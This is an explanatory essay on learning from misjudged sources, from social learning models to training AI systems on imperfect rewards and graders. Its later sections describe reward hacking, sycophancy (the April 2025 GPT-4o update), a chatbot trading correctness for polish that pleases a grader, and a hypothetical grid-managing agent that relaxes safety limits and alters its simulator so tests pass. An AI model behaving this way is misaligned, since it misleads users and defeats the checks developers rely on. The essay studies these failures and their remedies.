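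In another example, some people slant all evidence towards one state of the world. Everyone still learns the truth even if half the population slant it so strongly that a signal that should leave them 50% sure of that state makes them 75% sure. If they slant it more, or more people do so, learning fails. People who read the evidence correctly but don't realise that others slant it can then be just as wrong as those who slant it.

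These results are consistent with those of Frick and colleagues, who also find that people can still learn the truth despite small mistakes when there are finitely many states. With two states, a mistake has to be large before the wrong state fits the evidence better than the true one. The independent people in Bohren and Hauser's model also supply new evidence about the truth in every period. In Frick and colleagues' model, all the private evidence arrives at the start, and later choices increasingly reflect what people have inferred from one another.

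People also see different things in the two models. In Bohren and Hauser's, everyone sees the same history, so a person can work out what others believe and look for what else their choices reveal. In the other model, each person sees only the people she meets. She assumes the rest have found the truth by now, so she treats disappointing sales as evidence about the product.

Bohren and Hauser point to a later article by Frick, Iijima and Ishii in which learning is fragile even with finitely many states, because choices can stop being informative. In Bohren and Hauser's own setting, the truth fits the data strictly better than the alternative, so correct learning is a strict Berk–Nash equilibrium that small mistakes can't overturn.

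A product with independent testers and a simple question to answer is closer to Bohren and Hauser's model, while a habit with slow, hidden effects of uncertain size, which people judge mainly by watching each other, is closer to Frick and colleagues' model. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (2023) finds that a mistaken view of others can even make learning more efficient. For example, someone who slightly underrates what others know relies more on her own evidence, so later people can learn more from her choice.

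### Judging a new source by a familiar one

People misjudge advisers and institutions as well as crowds. *Learning Source Biases* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies someone who is certain but wrong about a familiar source's bias and uses that source to judge unfamiliar ones. The main example is a manager who predicts the productivity of employees from a minority group to set their pay.

Suppose these employees' productivity averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the manager knows this. Anna has rated staff for years, and the manager is sure she is fair. In fact, she rates members of this group 5 points too low on average. Ben is new and fair, but the manager has no fixed view of him and expects to learn about him from his ratings. Each also makes random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, unrelated to the other's.

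Over time, Anna's ratings of the group average 95 and Ben's average 100. Because the manager has no doubts about Anna, he attributes her low average to chance. Productivity and her random errors vary by the same amount, so he concludes that the employees were 2.5 points less productive than usual and that her errors lowered their ratings by another 2.5. He therefore estimates their productivity at 97.5, and since Ben rated the same employees at 100, he concludes that Ben is 2.5 points too generous.

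With two sources, the rule is

error about the new source's bias = error about the familiar source's bias × covariance of their ratings ÷ variance of the familiar source's ratings

Here the covariance is 100 and the variance is 200, so half of the 5-point error carries over to Ben.

This hurts the employees. Suppose one of them has a true productivity of 110 and neither rater makes a random error, so Anna rates her 105 and Ben rates her 110. A manager who knew both biases would correct Anna's rating to 110, then shrink the estimate towards 100 because ratings are noisy, and predict 106.7. The actual manager leaves Anna's rating alone, reduces Ben's to 107.5 and predicts 104.2. His predictions for this group are 2.5 points too low on average.

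The manager's predictions would have been exactly as biased without Ben. He et al. prove that the distortion depends only on the misjudged sources, a property they call DOOM. Adding new raters doesn't change it, however many there are or however accurate. If Ben made no random errors, the manager would rely on him completely but would still subtract 2.5 points from every rating. Ben does make the predictions less noisy, reducing their average squared error from about 56 to about 40.

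The manager's predictions would be more biased if Anna were more accurate. If her random errors had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 10, the manager could blame less on chance, so the bias would rise from 2.5 points to 4. He et al. conclude that companies may gain less than they hope from adding people to an evaluation panel or hiring outside consultants, since managers will judge the newcomers by the sources they already trust.

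This depends on the manager never doubting Anna. After thousands of ratings, chance can't plausibly explain an average of 95. If he had considered that either rater might be biased in any way, he would have compared each one's average with the known 100 and found both biases. He makes the mistake even if he isn't certain of an exact figure, as long as he rules out the possibility that Anna is too harsh.

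### Several misjudged sources

When the manager misjudges several sources, their effects can add up or cancel out. Define a source's precision as the variance of true productivity divided by the variance of that source's random errors. If the errors of different sources are unrelated, then

distortion = sum of (precision × error about bias) ÷ (1 + sum of precisions)

Both sums include only the sources whose biases the manager is certain about. Suppose Carl, another familiar rater, rates the group 5 points too high, and the manager thinks he is fair too. Unless the table states otherwise, every rater's random errors have a standard deviation of 10:

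| Familiar raters | Average error in the manager's predictions |
|---|---|
| Anna alone | 2.5 too low |
| Anna and another rater who is just as harsh | 3.3 too low |
| Anna and Carl | None |
| Anna and Carl, after the manager learns Carl's true bias | 1.7 too low |
| Anna and Carl, after training halves the spread of Anna's random errors | 2.5 too low |
| Anna and Carl, after training halves the spread of Carl's random errors | 2.5 too high |

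Correcting only one of two opposite mistakes, or training a rater to be more consistent, can make predictions worse. The company would need to know which sources the manager misjudges, and by how much, to choose the right remedy, and he probably can't tell them.

So far the manager has known how noisy the ratings are. If he has to learn this too, he notices that Anna's ratings differ from his expectations more than they should and concludes that ratings in general are noisier than he thought. His view of Ben stays the same, but he gives all ratings less weight. When Anna is the only misjudged source, this reduces the average distortion from 2.5 points to 2.2.

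A partial correction can then backfire even with only one misjudged source. If Anna rated the group 30 points too low, the manager would think ratings so unreliable that his predictions would be only 2.7 points too low on average. If training reduced her bias to 15 points, he would trust the ratings more, and his predictions would be 3.5 points too low. Without taking a side in the debate about whether programmes to reduce bias work, He and colleagues warn that a programme that does reduce bias may not improve decisions.

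### Evidence from experiments

These articles are theoretical, and the evidence they cite mostly concerns their assumptions. Frick and colleagues cite studies in which people misjudge how varied others' political attitudes, tastes and wealth are, or how many online recommendations are fake. Bohren and Hauser cite research on people who treat copied choices as independent evidence, overreact to new information, or assume that others share their preferences. The article by He and colleagues mentions a 2019 article by Bohren and others that combines theory with an experiment on mistaken beliefs about minorities. This research makes the assumptions plausible, but it doesn't directly test whether a small mistake about tastes can make a population certain of something false, or whether trust in a biased source makes an unbiased new source look biased.

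An experimenter could test the first mechanism by giving participants artificial tastes, paying them different amounts for the same choice, and telling them a slightly wrong distribution of those tastes. If the theory is right, beliefs should drift when there are many possible states but not when there are few. The drift might not show up in a short session, because people who remember everything they have seen would change their beliefs slowly.

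The experimenter would also need to know how participants interpret one another. Bohren and Hauser (2023), in *The Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, show that one can recover a person's wrong model from what she expects to believe after seeing new information and what she actually believes once she has seen it, both of which are easier to measure than the model itself.

To test the second mechanism, He and colleagues suggest changing the precision of one source at a time and measuring the pay gap between groups. In the example, training Ben should leave the gap unchanged, while training Anna should widen it. This pattern would be evidence for the mechanism and would also show which rater the manager had misjudged.

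## Training a system on a learned or imperfect reward

The manager formed false beliefs from Anna's ratings, but the employees in that example did nothing to raise their ratings. A company that trains an AI system on ratings changes the system's behaviour to raise its ratings, so the company both learns from the proxy and optimises it.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions with high rewards. The program's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, an action can be a whole reply.

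People can't rate the millions of replies a chatbot writes in training. Companies therefore collect a smaller number of human judgements and train a second program, called a reward model, to predict them. Typically, each person sees two replies and picks the better one. The reward model gives every reply a score, and a common formula links the scores to the choices:

chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

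When one reply scores one point higher than another, the reward model predicts that people will choose it 73% of the time. If people choose flattering replies over frank ones at that rate, the model will learn to score flattering replies one point higher, whether or not flattery helps the people choosing.

Like the woman with the wristband, the company then trusts a flawed record. It trains the chatbot to act like her brother, who cared only about a high reading.

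### A grader that makes mistakes

In mathematics and programming, a company can often replace human ratings with an automatic grader, but graders make mistakes. AI judges accept some wrong answers and rule-based checkers reject some right ones, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) gives the example of a checker that only compares text, which might reject 1/e² − 1/6 because its answer key has the equivalent (6 − e²)/6e².

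Suppose a grader passes right answers with probability a and wrong answers with probability b, and nothing else about an answer affects these chances. If a policy gives right answers a share x of the time, then

pass rate = ax + b(1 − x) = b + (a − b)x

If a grader passes right answers more often than wrong ones, and does so at the same rates for every policy, the policy with the most right answers still gets the highest average reward. Suppose the grader passes 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A policy that is right 60% of the time then has a pass rate of 60%, and one that is right 50% of the time has a pass rate of 55%. The grader's mistakes shrink the gap between the two policies from 10 percentage points to 5, but the better policy still scores higher.

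*Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that the outcome of training depends on the sign of Youden's index, which is the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. If the index is positive, wrong answers disappear during training and the noise mainly slows learning. If it is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones.

The argument breaks down when the system can change the features that cause the mistakes. Suppose a chatbot can either check its working carefully or put the effort into a polished explanation, and polish impresses the grader:

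| Style | Answers that are right | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 60% | 80% | 30% | 60% |
| Polished | 40% | 90% | 60% | 72% |

Within each style, right answers pass more often than wrong ones. But the polished style earns more reward, so training moves the chatbot towards it, and the share of right answers falls from 60% to 40%.

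The company could easily miss this beforehand. The grader judges 76% of careful answers correctly. If the chatbot initially uses the polished style for 1% of its answers, including those answers lowers the grader's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

### Experiments with noisy graders

Plesner and colleagues tested how much random error training can tolerate. They trained Qwen3 8B, a fairly small language model, on 374 short programming problems, each with three tests. The training method has the model write several programs for each problem, compares their scores, and makes the better ones more likely. They flipped some of the test results at random during training, then evaluated the model on 90 other problems without flipping any results.

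The model's score was 0.487 before training and about 0.89 after training with an error-free grader. One kind of noise reversed every result for a problem, so the worst program looked best. When this happened 20% of the time, the final score was within 1 percentage point of the error-free score, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. At 40% and above, the score dropped substantially. These results are imprecise. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference from the error-free score runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

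Reversing all the results for a problem reverses the update the model gets from it. If this happens with probability p, the average update is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, times the correct one. At 20% noise (p = 0.2), the model still learns in the right direction, at 60% of the usual strength. This calculation ignores the training method's limit on large updates and a fixed penalty for failing to present any code. Noise did not affect that penalty, so some of the improvement may come from better formatting rather than better programming.

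Errors that affect each program or test separately can change how the programs rank. At 10% noise, such errors reduced the model's best score to between 0.854 and 0.864, compared with about 0.89 when errors affected all the programs together. But Plesner and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once or twice.

In all these experiments, the errors were new each time the model saw a problem, so it couldn't learn to exploit them. An AI judge, however, may make the same mistake repeatedly. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the test results with an AI judge's predictions, the model's score peaked at 0.871 with a stronger judge and 0.704 with a weaker one. With the weaker judge, the score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's ratings kept rising.

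Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct work, but a smaller share of the work the weaker judge accepted was correct. This looks like the harm that results when a system learns to please its grader. However, each judge was used in only one run, and the judges' ratings and the test scores came from different problems.

Programming tests can also miss the same bug every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines this problem with a plan fixed in advance. Training on the leaky tests left performance on new problems within a margin chosen beforehand, which suggests little harm on average. But the leaks inflated the measured reward by about 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. This share was concentrated on a predictable set of tasks.

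Three unrelated kinds of model made the same characteristic mistakes before any training, so the tests only had to reward existing mistakes. A developer who checked only the average effect would have missed which behavior the tests were rewarding.

### Accurate on the data, wrong about the best reply

A reward model can fit its data very well and still lead to a terrible policy. Suppose a company has 10,000 replies written by its staff. The true values of 9,990 of them are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, and the reward model scores these exactly right. The other ten are confident fabrications with a true value of 0, but the reward model scores them 1.

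The scores have an average error of only 0.001 and a correlation of 0.99 with the true values. Yet a chatbot trained to get the highest possible score will write only confident fabrications. Its replies will be worth 0, although it could have written replies worth 0.8.

A reward that is accurate on the training data may still produce bad behaviour, because optimising a policy changes which cases come up (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*). For example, the average error weights each kind of reply by its share of the data, but a chatbot trained on the reward can write one rare kind that the reward scores too highly every time.

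If a kind of reply makes up a share d of the data, an average error of e allows an error of up to e ÷ d on that kind. Here, e and d are both 0.001, so the error on fabrications can be as large as 1. To guarantee an error of no more than 0.1 on replies this rare, the company would need an average error of at most 0.0001.

As with the drug register, rarer cases require greater accuracy. A chatbot with a vocabulary of 32,000 word fragments can write more than 10⁴⁵⁰ different replies of 100 fragments. Almost none of them will ever appear in a data set, so the company has to rely on the reward model to judge new replies correctly based on similar ones in the data.

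### When more training lowers the true reward

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward function as a "gold standard" and trained other reward models to imitate it. According to Karwowski and colleagues, training a language model against these imitations first raised its gold-standard score and then lowered it. The drop was smaller with larger reward models and more data. Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 2026 in their run with the weaker judge.

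Karwowski and colleagues looked for the same pattern in small artificial worlds where an agent had to cross a grid, walk past a cliff, or move through a random network or a branching tree. For each world they drew a true reward at random and made ten proxies by mixing it with a second random reward in different proportions. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward.

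In 19.3% of about 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below its peak. This frequency depends on which worlds and rewards were chosen, so it isn't an estimate of how often the same thing happens to chatbots. But these cases show that the drop can occur without a language model, human raters or an especially contrived reward.

They explain this geometrically, representing each policy as a point whose coordinates show how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The possible policies form a shape with flat sides. A reward assigns a fixed value to each action in each situation, so it defines a direction in which total reward rises fastest.

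Suppose a cleaning robot has ten hours to divide between floors and windows. An hour on floors is really worth 3 and an hour on windows is worth 1, but the proxy values them at 1 and 2, respectively. The robot starts with one hour on each and eight idle hours, which gives a true value of 4.

The proxy rises fastest if the robot adds two hours of windows for every hour of floors. The robot does this until it has no idle time left. It then spends about 3.7 hours on floors and 6.3 on windows, and because both tasks are useful, the true value has risen to 17.3. To raise the proxy further, the robot has to move time from floors to windows. Each hour it moves adds 1 to the proxy but subtracts 2 from the true value. It ends up spending all ten hours on windows, and the true value falls to 10.

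The change comes when the robot reaches the limit of what it can do and has to do less of one task to do more of another. Karwowski and colleagues measure the difference between two rewards as the angle between their directions, which is 45 degrees here. The smaller the angle, the less likely the true reward is to fall.

### Stopping early

This geometry leads to a stopping rule. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once

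gain in the proxy ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy

The robot's proxy has length √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24. While the robot has idle hours, its proxy reward rises by 2.24 for each unit of distance it moves, but once it starts to trade floors for windows, the reward rises by only 0.71. If θ is 45 degrees, the threshold is 1.58, so the rule stops the robot when its idle time runs out. If the company knew that θ was at most 18 degrees, the threshold would be 0.69 and the robot could continue, because every reward within that angle of the proxy would still be rising.

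In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the rule prevented every drop, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the size and type of world. Reward is lost because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would keep rising. For example, if floors are really worth 2 an hour and windows 3, the best plan is to spend all ten hours on windows, and a robot that stops at the same point as before loses 12% of the possible value.

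The company also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the true angle exceeds that limit, the true reward can fall as much as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from how the company learned the reward, or from a sample of expensive expert judgements.

### Can a fixed objective be safe?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a more alarming conclusion about very capable agents. In its model, a designer specifies a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer does this once, before the agent learns how its environment works and finds the policy that maximises the proxy.

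Their definition of a catastrophe uses two comparisons. An agent that knows nothing, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, does little harm. A very capable agent that pursues a reward unrelated to what people want may rearrange the world and destroy most of what they value. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen safety threshold between these two levels. (In the work by Kwa and colleagues, "catastrophic" only means no better than the starting point.)

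The theorem also assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, and that these values are unrelated to what the agent can achieve. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must then contain at least this much information about the true reward:

(1 ÷ A) × D

A is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome if it tried. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the safety threshold. The other lands heads with a probability equal to the average value from pursuing an unrelated reward, plus half the standard deviation of that value.

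Suppose these two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, and A is one in a billion. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the proxy must contain at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be far higher. They suggest describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes. The designer doesn't know which good outcomes will be possible, so she might have to describe millions or billions of them.

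In one example, an agent manages the software of an energy grid and gets a higher reward for fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them. It also changes the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The designer could forbid either action once she had thought of it, but there may be too many such actions to list.

This result depends largely on the assumption of independence, under which the designer learns nothing about other blackouts from learning that one is bad. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same true value, so that A becomes the chance that the agent can reach some member of a group. They argue that A would still be tiny, but their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

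Suppose instead that each group contains a billion outcomes, and each is attainable with a chance of one in a billion, independently of the others. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given group 63% of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 billion bits to about 4. Four bits may not be enough, because the theorem gives only a lower limit, but it no longer shows that a safe objective is impractical to specify.

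Marklund and colleagues' claim that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce holds only if human values generalise as poorly as the theorem assumes. They also show that an agent with very little information about the true reward can do better than an ignorant one, as long as it optimises weakly enough. The danger therefore comes from combining a fixed objective with extreme optimisation. They leave open whether this danger applies to systems that stop learning before people use them, since these may not be maximising any objective.

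### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI missed a flaw in its reward when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, in April 2025. The model became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and started to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that users sometimes favour agreeable replies, so their ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

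Changing the weights on reward signals can suddenly change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.6 and 0.8. If users' ratings have half the weight, the frank reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. If they have 70% of the weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.66. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's account gives no weights.

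Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings, so the trial had some of the same weakness as the reward.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the other results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

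The cause remains uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, which could have shown how much the new ratings contributed. The case is therefore stronger evidence that a flawed update can pass tests based on proxies than that the thumbs-up signal caused the flaw.

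### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising a system for moving too far from its starting policy. Instead of the reward alone, training maximises

average reward − β × divergence from the starting policy

The divergence is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a larger β keeps the system closer to its starting policy. This is meant to help because the reward model should be most reliable on the kinds of reply that policy already produces.

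Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting policy's rewards have heavy tails, some policies can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while diverging arbitrarily little from the starting policy. They do this by producing, on rare occasions, a reply whose reward is far higher than it deserves.

Suppose the chance that the reward model overrates a reply by more than t is 1 ÷ t², for any t above 1. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion replies. If the policy makes these replies ten million times as common, they still make up only one reply in 100,000. But they are overrated by about two million on average, so the average reward rises by about 20. The divergence is only about 0.00015, and 99.999% of the replies are the same as before, so the average true value hardly changes.

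If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 20 would require a divergence of 200, so the penalty would rule out such a policy. Kwa and colleagues also prove that with light-tailed, independent errors, loosening the penalty can raise the average true value without limit, as stricter selection can.

Training might not find the policies that the heavy-tailed result describes, because it can raise the reward in other ways. The problem may also be absent from some existing reward models. Kwa and colleagues searched for text that would get an extreme reward from one of them. Giving the highest-scoring text they found as 1% of replies would have raised the average reward by only about 0.03, at a divergence of 13.35. Choosing the highest-scoring ordinary replies would have raised it far more at the same divergence. But they couldn't search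 all possible texts, and a future reward model may have heavier tails.

A developer could also cap the reward so that no reply can be overrated by a million. Kwa and colleagues point out that this creates a new error if some outcomes really do have extreme values. For example, a capped reward would give a stock-trading program no more incentive to avoid a ruinous loss than a large one.

### Sampling from the best trusted actions

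Another approach directly limits how much more common any action can become. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which takes a set of trusted actions, such as replies written by staff, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction q.

Suppose the trusted policy takes an action with probability p. Picking from the best fraction q can raise this to at most p ÷ q. If the proxy's average error on the trusted actions, ignoring sign, is c, then

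expected error ≤ sum of (p ÷ q) × size of the error = c ÷ q

This bound doesn't depend on how heavy-tailed the errors are or whether they are independent of true value. When q is 10%, no action can become more than ten times as common, whereas the divergence penalty allowed some replies to become ten million times as common.

The ten fabrications among the company's 10,000 replies show the effect:

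| Share of replies to pick from | Fabrications among them | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.40 |
| Best 10% | 1% | 0.75 |
| Best 5% | 2% | 0.76 |
| Best 1% | 10% | 0.72 |
| Best 0.2% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Best 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

The average error in the original data is 0.001, so the bound limits the expected error to 0.01 for the top-scoring 10% and 0.1 for the top 1%. In this example the errors reach those limits because the fabrications have the highest scores. Picking from the top 5% gives almost the full benefit of choosing good replies, with little risk of choosing a fabrication.

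The company needs some idea of c to choose q sensibly, but a sample of trusted actions may not show how common rare disasters are. The method also can't produce a reply much better than anything in the trusted set, which matters if the company wants the system to do things that people can't.

Ranking whole plans is also important. If a system picks from the best 10% of options at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of steps can become up to ten billion times as common. Picking one complete plan from the best 10% limits the increase to a factor of ten.

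### Collecting fresh ratings

Neither the penalty nor the quantilizer corrects errors in the reward. A company can correct them during training by collecting ratings of the replies its chatbot currently writes. If staff checked 100 of the original replies at random, they would find no fabrications about 90% of the time. Once half of the chatbot's replies were fabrications, a random check of 100 would find about 50. The chatbot's behaviour would then provide evidence that its reward was wrong, just as making every child play chess provided evidence against the parents' belief.

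Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the objective in this way, since their theorem covers only a fixed objective. They suggest that an agent could also ask about outcomes it is uncertain about. Karwowski and colleagues propose a related use for their stopping rule, which could show when the company needs more information about the true reward before training continues. The company would then not have to settle every possible trade-off in advance.

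Fresh ratings arrive only after the system has changed, so they can come too late if one bad action does serious harm. The company can reduce this risk by collecting the ratings in a test environment, or by combining them with a penalty or a quantilizer that slows the change.

New ratings also help only if the raters recognise the mistake. OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings came from users, some of whom may have liked being flattered. More of these ratings could have strengthened the reward model's bias toward flattery. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, and said it would block a launch over concerns about a model's behaviour even if user trials looked good.
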